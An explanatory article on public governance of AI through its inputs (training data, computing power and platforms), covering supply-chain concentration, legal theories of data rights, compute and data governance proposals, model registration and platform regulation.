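# Public oversight of AI through datasets, platforms and computing power

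## What AI is built from, and who can act on it

Input governance is the use of public rules and institutions to act on the things artificial intelligence (AI) depends on: the data used to train models, the computing power used to train and run them, and the platforms that bring them to users. Examples include a ministry deciding whether to allow the export of a chip and a court ordering a company to destroy a dataset. Most AI law instead gives people legal claims against companies or sets rules for the finished system.

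*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four key inputs to AI: human capital, data, algorithms and compute (computing power). Many separate organisations supply them. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) define the AI supply chain as a network of organisations whose links matter to developing or deploying AI. They call one organisation "upstream" of another if it provides inputs the other needs. They traced about 9,700 organisations from some 13,000 public documents. Their map misses private deals, which leave no public documents, and is most complete around the 36 large model developers where the search began.

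Claude, the language model of the US company Anthropic, is a convenient example to follow through this network. Anthropic described its suppliers in a prospectus it published in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public.

### From text to a trained model

A dataset is a collection of examples that a developer assembles for training. For a language model, most of the examples are text from the internet. Developers and data workers collect the raw material, clean it and remove duplicates, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. They may also filter the data, which means removing material such as private details or dangerous instructions before training starts. Firms such as Scale AI and Mercor sell developers more data and human labelling.

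Several public bodies have power over this step. Data protection authorities enforce the rules on personal data in datasets. In Europe, personal data can include a name that a crawler copied from a public web page. Courts decide whether copying a book to train AI infringes copyright. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models, the EU AI Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Research funders also have influence because they pay for some datasets outright.

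In the next stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to improve its prediction of the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. Nvidia's H100 chip performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so one chip would need over 3,000 years to complete such a run. A hundred thousand of them, working at 40 percent of top speed, would need about a month.

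In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. Lawmakers have used training compute to set compute thresholds, which are amounts above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. Fine-tuning then trains it further on smaller, chosen datasets, such as a set of radiological images. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer. Fine-tuning uses less compute than pre-training but a lot of labour. A developer can also use distillation, which trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as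 few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

Different policies affect different stages of AI development. Rules on access to data and compute affect pre-training most, while data curation and some kinds of fine-tuning depend more on labour costs, platform policies and the law on hiring contractors across borders.

### Chips, buildings and electricity

Anthropic spreads its work over Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD, according to the prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Its own software routes jobs among them, partly to avoid depending on any one supplier. It can't avoid such dependence further up the supply chain, where the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into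 a working AI chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared concentration in these markets using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25² = 2,500. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

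| Market | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three firms) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

The top row is the least certain because it relies on usage data from a single routing service, OpenRouter. The middle rows are harder to dispute. TSMC's 90 percent share, for example, gives 8,100 by itself, however the other suppliers divide the rest.

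Akimitsu concludes that antitrust law cannot reach the most concentrated steps, because they are under foreign or state control, and that governments compete over them through export controls and industrial policy instead. This slightly overstates the limits of antitrust law, since China's competition regulator opened a case against Nvidia, an American company, in December 2024. But export-control offices do have more direct power over these steps. The US Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's machines. China put gallium, a metal that chipmakers need in small amounts, under export licensing in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States the following year.

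The finished chips go into data centres, which need land and a lot of electricity. Planning authorities decide whether to permit them, and energy regulators and grid operators decide how soon they get power. Data centres used 4.4 percent of US electricity in 2023, and Akimitsu cites projections of 6.7 to 12 percent for 2028. A new US power plant typically waits about five years for a grid connection, up from less than two years in 2008.

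Anthropic has begun to arrange its own data centres under the name Anthropic Direct. Its partners will find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them for $125.2 billion over five years. A planning officer reviewing an application for one of these sites may well be dealing with a partner company that the public has never connected with Claude.

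### Delivery to users

Anthropic still gets most of its compute from cloud companies, which rent out computers in their own data centres. Its main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in 2026 it added deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. In total, Anthropic has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, own stakes in it and buy its products. The prospectus lists the risk that they will put their own computing needs first, or learn about Anthropic's plans from what it orders.

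A model is one part of an AI product. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that OpenAI built by adding a chat window, web access, content filters and other parts. Businesses can also send requests directly to a model through a programming interface, run by either the developer or a cloud company. The cloud companies that rent computers to Anthropic also sell access to its models, and these partners brought in 48 percent of its revenue, according to Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks*.

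Clouds, app stores, social networks, model-hosting sites and search engines are all platforms, meaning services through which others reach users, data or computing. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) includes people who use AI passively, through a search engine or a recommendation feed, among the users at the end of the chain. Competition authorities have the clearest powers over platforms. The European Commission can impose duties on the largest ones under the EU's Digital Markets Act, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has studied the partnerships between cloud companies and model developers.

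The chain also continues past the user, because developers train later models on some of the feedback and usage data they collect. This is one reason Cen and colleagues prefer to call it a network.

### Rights, models and inputs

Suppose a developer has trained a model on hospital records that it had no right to use. Public authorities could respond through datasets, platforms or computing power.

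One route is through the patients, who can use their formal rights. These are legal claims that a person or owner can bring, such as access, erasure, objection, explanation or copyright. A patient might ask the developer what it holds about them and demand that it erase the record. This works only if the patient knows about the record and pursues the claim, a limitation that critics of the rights-based approach emphasize.

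Oversight could also focus on the finished model. Testers could prompt it in many ways to see whether it repeats anything from the patients' records, and auditors could inspect the developer's safeguards. This approach examines what the model does, regardless of who the patients are. Testing can miss a record if none of the prompts gets the model to repeat it.

The third approach is to act on the training data. An authority could require the developer to declare its data sources before training, forbid the hospital to hand the records over, or order the developer to destroy the dataset afterwards. This doesn't depend on a patient complaining or a tester finding the right prompt, but the authority does need some way to learn what is in the dataset.

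Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) make a similar division on the technical side in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, listing data, compute, models and deployment as separate targets of oversight. Checking a company's claims involves different work for each target. Claims about data require confirming what a developer trained on, and claims about compute require confirming where a chip is and what kind of work it is doing. They warn that many of the tools they describe are still hypothetical.

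Oversight of inputs and oversight of models overlap in practice. A compute threshold measures an input, but it often triggers a duty to test the finished model. Writers also disagree about how much attention inputs already get. The legal scholar Julie Cohen, in *Public Utility for What?*, writes that AI governance in the United States and Europe has concentrated on models and their uses and neglected datasets. Tech Policy Press' *Landscaping infrastructures for the digital ecosystem* describes training datasets and models as well watched, and the other inputs that make models possible as neglected.

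### Five kinds of lever

A lever is a specific power over an input. There are five kinds:

- Disclosure: under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models must publish a training-data summary, a document describing the sources and kinds of data they used.
- Licence: a company needs the US government's permission to export the most advanced AI chips to China.
- Condition on access: in 2024 the US government proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, a know-your-customer (KYC) duty.
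- Remedy: in 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures, an early deletion order.
- Public supply: a Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, as Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) recounts.

Levers can be combined. Public compute is computing power that a government owns, funds or allocates for research or public purposes. Open Source Initiative's *A data pathway to building public AI* recommends allocating it on conditions tied to public goals, which combines supply with a condition on access. The authority that holds a lever can also have others operate it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies keep records, verify customers' activity and help with enforcement on the government's behalf. This would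 apply only to the most advanced models, not to all rented compute as in the US proposal.

Some of these levers, such as export licensing, are powers that long predate AI and are now applied to it. The term "infrastructure-based innovation" is narrower and covers only new public institutions or rules that shape the shared resources AI depends on, without granting individuals rights. "Innovation" refers to the institution or rule, and the technology involved may be ordinary. Sources differ on what "infrastructure" includes. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) uses it for compute, data resources and cloud platforms, while *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) adds energy networks, telecommunications and specialised technical labour.

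One example would be the National Data Library, which Britain's Labour Party proposed in its 2024 manifesto and the Open Data Institute describes as a way to support the AI sector. India already has working examples. The Global Center on AI Governance's *What can we learn from India's infrastructure-led approach to AI governance* points to public digital systems such as UPI, the country's payments network. Many companies can join these systems on terms their designers set in advance, which gives the designers a say over every company that connects.

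### Kinds of evidence

Outsiders know little about how companies develop the most advanced models, and the *International AI Safety Report* counts this among the main gaps in the evidence. Researchers have had to study datasets, platforms and computing power through whatever access they could get, and their results differ considerably in what they can establish.

| Kind of evidence | What people do | What it can show |
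|---|---|---|
| Theory | Reason from how law, markets and technology work | Which levers could work, if the assumptions hold |
| Measurement | Compare training compute with what models can do | Whether a threshold picks out the intended models |
| Observation | Follow controls already in force, such as chip export rules | How companies and smugglers behaved; causes are hard to isolate |
| Feasibility studies | Examine what cloud companies and chips could report | Whether a rule is technically possible, though not whether anyone would obey it |
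| Experiments | Train similar models with and without certain data | Cause and effect, for the models and methods tested |
| Audits | Check companies' published documents against a list | How much companies disclose; its truth is a separate matter |
| Case reports | Trace individual orders by courts and regulators | What an authority achieved at least once |
| Programme records | Count what public schemes supplied, and to whom | Who received compute or data, but seldom what they would have done without it |
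| Surveys and votes | Poll residents or count ballots on data centres | Whether people consent, among those who answered or turned out |

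## Theory: why individual rights may not be enough

The formal rights of access, erasure and objection come from data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, also lets people refused a loan by an automated system ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Copyright lets authors and publishers sue a company that copies their work, or charge it for a licence.

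These claims work best when a person can point to a particular record, decision or copy, and AI training makes that harder. A developer can delete a hospital record from its dataset, but a model already trained on that record stays the same. Kamp notes in *From property to power* that data is hard to erase from models, and that models infer things far beyond what anyone gave them. A model's decisions are also hard to explain. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that no programmer wrote the rules a large model follows, and that people can't yet interpret the billions of steps involved. So a bank that uses such a model to judge applicants may have no real explanation to give them.

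Cohen doubts that compulsory copyright licensing would improve training sets, because much of the poor material online is also under copyright. A developer that paid for this material would have the same dataset at a higher cost. She also expects developers to look for ways around the requirement, as some already do.

### Data about one person reveals others

Better-drafted rights might fix some of this. Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that they would still miss the main harm. The most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn about groups, and can then apply what they learn to people who never gave them data.

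Viljoen bases her main example on a real test. In 2018 activists reported that the FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to images of thousands of prisoners' tattoos to develop tattoo recognition software. She imagines a company that sells such software to the police. Adam's tattoo goes into the database, the software associates it with a gang, and the police later detain Ben, who has the same tattoo.

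If the prison photographed Adam against his will, a right to refuse would probably protect both men, since Adam would use it. But suppose Adam has left the gang, regrets joining, and wants to help identify members, so he posts a photo of his tattoo, labeled as a gang tattoo, on a site for tattoo enthusiasts. The company then buys the site. Adam has consented to the use and approves of it, so his right to refuse does not protect Ben.

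Viljoen calls the relation between Adam and the company vertical and the relation between Adam and Ben horizontal. Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, illustrates the vertical relation with the example of uploading a photo of a new dog to Instagram. More broadly, the horizontal relation connects everyone whose data the company collects with everyone on whom it uses the result. Data protection law deals almost entirely with the vertical relation.

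People who never consented to data collection can far outnumber those who did. About 270,000 people installed the app through which the consultancy Cambridge Analytica took data from Facebook. Through their friends and family, the company obtained about 87 million profiles, or some 320 for each person who installed it. A company can also infer private facts that a person never disclosed. If an employer infers from traits a woman shares with others that she is 95 percent likely to be in early pregnancy, keeping her fertility-tracking app private hardly helps her. Even what LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* calls "gold standard consent" does not prevent this, since people can only consent for themselves.

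Paying people for their data doesn't help Ben either. Most private data trusts, in which people pool their rights and a trustee negotiates for them, have the same problem, because Adam can join but Ben has no standing. Viljoen prefers public institutions that weigh both groups' interests, and suggests that statistical agencies and libraries could grow into the role.

This is a good argument against relying on consent, but it doesn't show that an authority should act on the data. A legislature could protect Ben by restricting how police use the finished system, for example by forbidding them to detain anyone because of a tattoo match. The case for input governance also needs a reason to think that the problem starts in the dataset and that later rules can't fix it.

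### Datasets as infrastructure

Cohen offers such a reason by treating large datasets as infrastructure. The idea draws on Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder, who in 1996 proposed asking "when—not what—is an infrastructure" (quoted in Schramm 2026, *Infrastructural Ordering*). A cook treats the water system as a fixed part of making dinner, while a city planner treats it as something to redesign. People stop noticing infrastructure once they depend on it, and notice it again when it breaks.

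Schramm's example is the Starlink satellite network. In autumn 2022, Ukrainian forces attacking Russian positions in Crimea lost their connection in some areas because of a decision by Elon Musk, who controls the company. Musk later indicated that he had declined to activate the service over parts of Crimea, rather than switching it off. Schramm considers the difference secondary, since either way one man decided and answered to nobody. The law holds companies to account through rules, which power exercised through equipment may not break.

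Schramm reserves "infrastructure" for systems that others depend on across several areas of life and can't easily replace. Cohen uses the word more broadly and coins the term "datastructures" for vast datasets that shape social and economic activity, together with the arrangements for collecting, storing and exchanging them. For example, a platform company gives app developers ready-made software for maps, adverts or logins, which sends data about the app's users back to the platform. The operator of a road can control its traffic, but whoever controls the mapping data can also steer people away from certain destinations or restrict where particular people go.

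Developers keep the details of their training data secret, but Cohen considers it clear that the leading models learn from a lot of platform content, such as YouTube videos, Reddit threads and social media feeds. Users made much of it on sites that reward whatever gets attention. Advertisers and influencers produced some of it for money, and AI systems generate a growing share. In Cohen's account, a model also absorbs the patterns of those sites, including which kinds of post spread and invite imitation. "All the data" on the internet would therefore look different if companies had built the platforms another way.

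She blames these patterns for two failures of generative AI. The first is presenting invented information as fact, which she calls "simulation" rather than the usual "hallucination" because "hallucination" suggests that a model sees and understands. The second is amoral or antisocial output, which she calls "sociopathy". She thinks the usual term, "misalignment", makes a social problem sound purely technical. Her examples include an AI-generated scene of the cartoon character SpongeBob flying a plane into the twin towers, and fluent arguments for the racist theory that minorities are "replacing" white people.

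The explanation is more convincing for sociopathy than for simulation. A model's racist arguments must have a source, and these platforms contain many such arguments. But Cohen attributes invented citations to models predicting the expected form of an answer, which a model trained only on encyclopaedias would also do. She accepts that some simulation will always remain. Legal argument cannot establish how much the platforms add. That would require training matched models with and without the platforms' content, and Cohen reports no such experiment.

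### Four approaches and their replacements

Cohen argues that the four most popular ways of improving AI all leave the dataset alone. For each she suggests a replacement.

| Approach | Objection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | Companies publish a model's weights but keep its training data secret | Compulsory disclosure of where data came from and how the dataset is organised |
| Alignment, meaning adjusting a trained model to improve its answers | It spends great effort removing bad patterns that need not have gone in | Keep distorting data out of the supply chain |
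| Risk assessment | It tests models and their uses, and reaches the data only indirectly | Limit the scale of data and energy use |
| Acceleration, meaning more data, chips and power | It feeds models more of the same material | Design better datasets in public institutions |

The first replacement is the easiest to imagine. "Datasheets for Datasets" already provides a template, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. Cohen thinks disclosure must be compulsory, because financial regulators learned that trusting companies and the auditors they hire works badly. A company could describe a dataset's sources and structure without publishing its contents. The EU's training-data summary is a partial version of this.

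Her second replacement goes much further. When regulators find a chemical hazardous in any amount, they remove it from the supply chain, starting with the manufacturer. She would do the same with data about user engagement and data from paid promotion and networks of fake accounts. Synthetic data, which AI systems generate for training, would need supervision and records. But engagement is a poor guide to harm. Votes on Reddit can raise a conspiracy theory or a correct guide to repairing a boiler, and a regulator would need some way to tell them apart at the scale of the internet.

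Cohen doubts that fines or higher prices would curb waste by companies this rich, and notes that Bitcoin miners escaped limits by crossing borders or hijacking other people's computers. She wants direct limits on scale, research grants for methods that need less data and compute, and a ban on government purchases of AI built on distorted or wasteful datasets. Her fourth replacement is mostly a research programme on how to specify public datasets without dictating their content, what librarians already know about organising knowledge, and how to protect public information systems from authoritarian attack.

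She overreaches when she calls it "virtually certain" that more powerful models trained on existing datasets will make both failures worse, since she gives no measurements of either failure over time. She argues partly that models trained on synthetic data may "collapse" into nonsense, but she also cites critics who consider some versions of this easy to avoid, and developers already get useful models through distillation. She is more careful about the framework as a whole, which she offers as a set of options to explore. She also sets aside the First Amendment, which she doesn't think should be a serious obstacle. This leaves a large question open, because a US court might well treat a ban on training with promotional material as a restriction on speech.

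### Access, monopoly and utility law

Several legal scholars would rather treat AI like electricity or the railways. Public-utility law traditionally sets prices and requires companies to serve everyone on fair terms. Cohen agrees that this helps with access. But an electricity grid can run on coal, nuclear power or wind, and utility law largely left that choice to the companies. The United States needed separate laws, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, to limit pollution from power plants. A utility rule for AI could likewise give every start-up fair access to a dataset without changing what the dataset contains.

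Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, make the fullest case for the utility approach. They divide AI into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. New applications appear constantly, but they depend on lower layers that a few companies control. Those companies can raise prices, favour their own products or copy their customers' ideas. The authors expect rules set in advance to work better than antitrust cases, which come after the harm. Their tools include:

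- structural separation, which stops a company in one layer from also competing in another
- non-discrimination rules, which make a supplier treat all customers alike
- interoperability rules, which let customers combine or switch services
- public options, in which the government offers a service of its own

*Monopolization in Generative AI Market* contains related proposals for "compute neutrality", with a nationalised supply of compute if all else fails.

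The premise of market concentration holds better for some layers of AI than for others. By Akimitsu's figures, advanced packaging is highly concentrated, while cloud infrastructure and the use of leading models both fall below the US threshold for high concentration. Such an index doesn't measure ownership ties between cloud companies and model developers, but the case for utility rules is still weaker for models than for chip production. Reason's *Will Antitrust Policy Smother the Power of AI?* makes a different objection, that AI could help small firms compete with large ones if regulators left it alone.

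Narechania and Sitaraman treat data as a sublayer of the model layer. Cohen calls this kind of grouping a category error, because data shapes a model before anyone builds it. Opening up the cloud market would let more companies train models, but if Cohen is right, their models would mostly have the same faults.

### A collective right to AI

Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue for a "Right to AI" held by communities rather than individuals. It is inspired by the philosopher Henri Lefebvre's idea that residents have a right to shape their city. While a right to explanation lets one person question one decision, the Right to AI would let communities help set a system's goals, decide how it uses data, and choose what risks to accept. The paper also argues that because people produce data together, they should own and manage it together, for example through data trusts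 with legally enforceable ownership.

One account describes four levels of public control over AI. At the lowest, people are only consumers. At the second, companies consult their users, and at the third, governments set the rules. At the highest, citizens control datasets and oversee AI through assemblies. In fields such as medicine and aviation, communities would set the objectives and specialists would handle the technical work.

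The evidence comes from nine participatory projects. In one, WeBuildAI, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations designed an algorithm for allocating donations. When researchers ran it on past data, it gave organisations serving poor areas with little access to food higher priority than the human-led method had. In another, volunteers built datasets for machine translation in more than 30 African languages, and outsiders later turned some of this community work into commercial assets. Mushkani and colleagues admit that many such projects share knowledge more than power. Most are also small and local, so they provide little evidence about whether citizens could manage the training data of a leading model.

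In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) describes working with 30 community organisations in Montréal for two years to build a dataset of preferences about public spaces, then using it to fine-tune an image model. In 2,100 comparisons with the original model, residents preferred the new one 700 times and the original 300 times, and were neutral 1,100 times. Mushkani takes the neutral answers as a sign that people need to deliberate further, but they could also mean that most residents saw little difference, in which case the few with strong views would end up deciding.

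### Registration

Hadfield asks for much less, only that governments know which advanced models exist, as they know about cars, pesticides and companies. The political scientist James Scott calls this "legibility". Early states made people take surnames and mapped their land so that officials could tax them. Hadfield writes that by mid-2025 China had registration regimes for algorithms and chatbots, while the United States had none specifically for AI.

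Under a plan she published with two co-authors in 2023, developers would report each advanced model's size, its training compute, the amount and sources of its data, the tests they had run, and the risks they knew of. The government would keep this information confidential. The plan sets the initial threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because the state lacks knowledge of models beyond that point, whether or not danger begins there.

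Enforcement would rest largely on buyers. A company that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, as an employer does for failing to check that a new worker may legally work in the country. Foreign developers would have to register if they wanted customers. If officials discovered a serious danger, they could suspend a model's registration and so stop its lawful commercial use. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch", though it would work much better for a model that customers reach through the developer's servers than for one they have downloaded. She leaves open whether a business should have to check registration when it runs a downloaded copy internally.

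She would also register AI agents, systems that carry out plans on their own, for example by hiring suppliers and signing contracts. Someone cheated by an agent could then look up which person or company to sue. Here registration makes formal rights easier to exercise, since a legal claim achieves little against a defendant nobody can identify.

### Objections and replies

Nobody has tried most of these proposals on advanced AI, so their supporters argue by analogy with water, electricity, chemicals and company law. An analogy can show how a measure would work, but not how much harm it would prevent, what it would cost, or whether officials would use it well.

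Civil libertarians can object that formal rights also protect people from the authority itself. The tattoo example supports them, because in its first version a prison took the photograph and Adam's right to refuse would have protected both men. Viljoen keeps some individual rights, including a right not to be singled out from statistics about a population and rights over biometric identifiers. But she defends compulsory data collection for services such as healthcare and water if a legitimate democratic process has set its purpose. A majority could vote for a gang database, and Ben would then need a court and a right that the majority couldn't remove. The new institutions would therefore have to supplement formal rights.

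Control over inputs may also strengthen the state or the largest companies. China already encourages developers to use datasets that fit "core socialist values". Cohen replies that a democracy can regulate the quality of data without controlling its content. That distinction may be hard to maintain, since an official with the power to exclude "distortive" data will have some say over what the word means. An off-switch carries a similar risk. Schramm recounts that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If the government had been able to suspend the model's registration, it would have had another way to put pressure on the company.

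Cohen's own history of energy law shows incumbent companies using the rules that protect them to resist change. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that waiting also helps incumbents, who use the time to build political and economic power. Hadfield suggests licensing several private regulators to compete for AI companies' business, an idea she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government would set the required outcomes and shut down any regulator that missed them. She thinks companies would probably be no more likely to capture these regulators than public ones. This depends on the government being able to measure the outcomes, and she accepts that the science of testing AI for risk is still undeveloped.

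Requiring permission in advance can also slow useful work. Hadfield's registry avoids most of this problem because developers would only have to disclose information, not pass a test. Narechania and Sitaraman add that the market may already hold back innovation, and that fair access to chips and clouds would help new companies. Neither reply applies to Cohen's supply-chain bans. A university team that wanted to train a model to detect fake accounts or hidden advertising would need the data she proposes to remove. Lawmakers could exempt research, but an official would then have to decide who qualified.

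## Theory: which inputs an authority can control

An authority that wants to act on inputs still has to work out which ones it can control. The best-known answer is compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and 17 co-authors including Hadfield, starts from the fact that a chip is a physical object. Data, algorithms and trained models, by contrast, are information, and anyone with a copy can make another.

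### Compute

They credit compute with four useful properties: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it comes from a concentrated supply chain.

Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes so much of it. Amazon announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2023. The chips and servers alone would draw more than 25 megawatts, about as much as tens of thousands of American homes. A site like that needs permits and a grid connection, and it usually shows up on satellite images. But the images don't show what the computers are doing, and most large data centres mainly do ordinary computing.

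Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Published information is harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second, while there is no comparable unit for researchers' skill.

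Some steps in chip production depend on one company. By comparison, between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each item of equipment on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which countries coordinate nuclear export rules.

These properties matter most during training. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest openly released models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody yet knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. An authority that waits until a dangerous model exists will therefore find it much harder to locate than the chips needed to train it.

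### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues say that control over compute would give governments three capacities.

Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the location and computing power of their largest clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A more ambitious idea is an international chip registry. Every AI chip would carry a unique identifier, and makers and resellers would report each transfer, so auditors could notice missing chips.

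Allocation means influencing who gets compute and what they use it for. A mild example is providing public compute for researchers. A drastic one is a "compute reserve", in which governments buy most of the leading chips and then sell or lease them at a chosen pace. Its managers might review the state of AI safety every six months and, if they were worried, fill only half of each order. The drawbacks are that chips would lose value in storage and a few officials would control how fast a technical field advances.

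Enforcement means preventing or responding to violations. Manufacturers could build chips that exchange data at full speed with only a small number of others, making them poorly suited to very large training clusters. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, noted that no such chips existed yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a simpler approach of selling the newest chips only to developers who accept oversight.

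### Data

*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) lists five properties that make data hard to govern and proposes a measure to counter each.

| Property of data | Why it causes trouble | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-rival | One developer's use leaves just as much for the next | Dataset security: developers guard datasets as closely as they guard models |
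| Non-excludable | Once data is online, almost anyone can take it | Dataset reporting: large developers and data vendors show their datasets to a government auditor |
| Replicable | Perfect copies cost almost nothing | Canary tokens: publishers put traceable markers in dangerous material |
| Open to tampering | Attackers can plant harmful text where crawlers will collect it | Mandatory filtering: developers remove dangerous material before training |
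| Easy to conceal | A dataset can travel encrypted, or on a hard drive | KYC duty: data vendors verify who their large customers are |

Canary tokens are random strings of characters that mark web pages to be excluded from training data. A laboratory that published a risky procedure would put a token in the page and register it with an authority. The authority would privately tell developers which tokens to look for, and they would have to drop any page containing one. The scheme would cost little and would probably work on careless developers. But a dishonest developer could delete the tokens and keep the text, or use the register to find the most dangerous pages.

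The other measures have gaps too. A KYC duty for vendors doesn't cover text that a developer collects directly from the web, because no vendor is involved. Dataset security protects against theft but doesn't constrain the developer's own choices. It also conflicts slightly with reporting, since every extra inspector is another person who could leak the data. For filtering, government safety agencies would set the criteria and auditors would check that developers applied them. But the criteria would have the same problem as Cohen's supply-chain bans, because a model may need to have seen racist text to recognise it.

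Hausenloy and colleagues propose starting with canary tokens to find out how much unauthorised use there is, then adding reporting and KYC, and then filtering and security if they still seem necessary. This keeps early costs down, but it leaves filtering, which has the most direct effect on what a model learns, to the final stage.

They also hope that scarcity will make data easier to control. Developers could run out of suitable public text between 2026 and 2032, and an authority could then step in at each remaining source. But they overstate how quickly the need for data grows when they write that it rises roughly in line with compute. The DeepMind study they cite found that developers should divide extra compute evenly between a larger model and more data, so 100 times the compute calls for only about 10 times the data. Synthetic data is a bigger problem, as they accept, because a developer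 can generate it in private without any supplier.

Data gives an authority little control by itself, but it can complement oversight of compute. As *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out, compute can show that a training run took place but not what data went into it. An auditor who learned of a large run from a cloud company's records would know whose dataset to ask for.

### Platforms

Large platforms are easy for authorities to find because they need to be visible to the public. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to this group (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission keeps a public register of these services, which lists each service's user numbers (such as 104.3 million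 for the shopping site AliExpress) and the company responsible for it.

It's harder to say what a rule on a platform covers, because one service can do many things. ChatGPT had 159.1 million search users in the EU, and the Commission designated it as a search engine. But most people use it to chat, often without any web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it remains to be seen whether the chat function will ever get its own designation.

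Platforms also carry speech. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess the risks its service poses to elections, minors and media pluralism, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Regulators will judge how ChatGPT selects and cites news sources. A government could use that power to favor its allies, and would have much less opportunity to do so if its officials were counting chips.

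Laws that classify platforms by number of users also miss some that are very important to AI. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) observes that model-hosting sites tend to fall below the size thresholds in platform law. Most of their direct users are developers, but the products those developers build may reach far more people.

The table below compares the three inputs. The ratings for compute and data are the judgements of Sastry and colleagues. They did not rate platforms, so those ratings are inferences from the European rules and the market shares of cloud companies.

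| | Compute | Data | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High: large sites that use a lot of power | Low: datasets are easy to hide | High: public services with known owners |
| Excludable | High: the holder can disconnect a user | Medium: possible until someone publishes the data | Medium: a site can ban a user but can't recall a downloaded model |
| Quantifiable | High: chips and operations | Medium: size is easier to measure than content | Medium: users are easier to count than influence |
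| Concentrated supply | High: one to three firms at several steps | Low: anyone who posts online is a producer | Medium to high: a few large firms in most markets |
| What an authority can learn | Who could train a large model | What a model may have learned | Who reaches the public, and how |
| Main weakness | Models need less compute each year | Copying and synthetic data | Many functions, and disputes over speech |

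### Risks and safeguards

Sastry and colleagues devote a long section to how compute governance could go wrong, and they disagree among themselves about which of their measures, if any, governments should adopt.

Reports on what customers do with rented computers could expose personal information and trade secrets. A regulator's files on every large training run would be an obvious target for spies, and staff who left the regulator to work for an AI developer would take some knowledge of its competitors with them.

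Like other controls over inputs, the measures could also strengthen incumbent companies and help officials suppress dissent. If a regulator can switch chips off remotely, a hacker may be able to too. Heim and colleagues conclude that some things are "better ungoverned".

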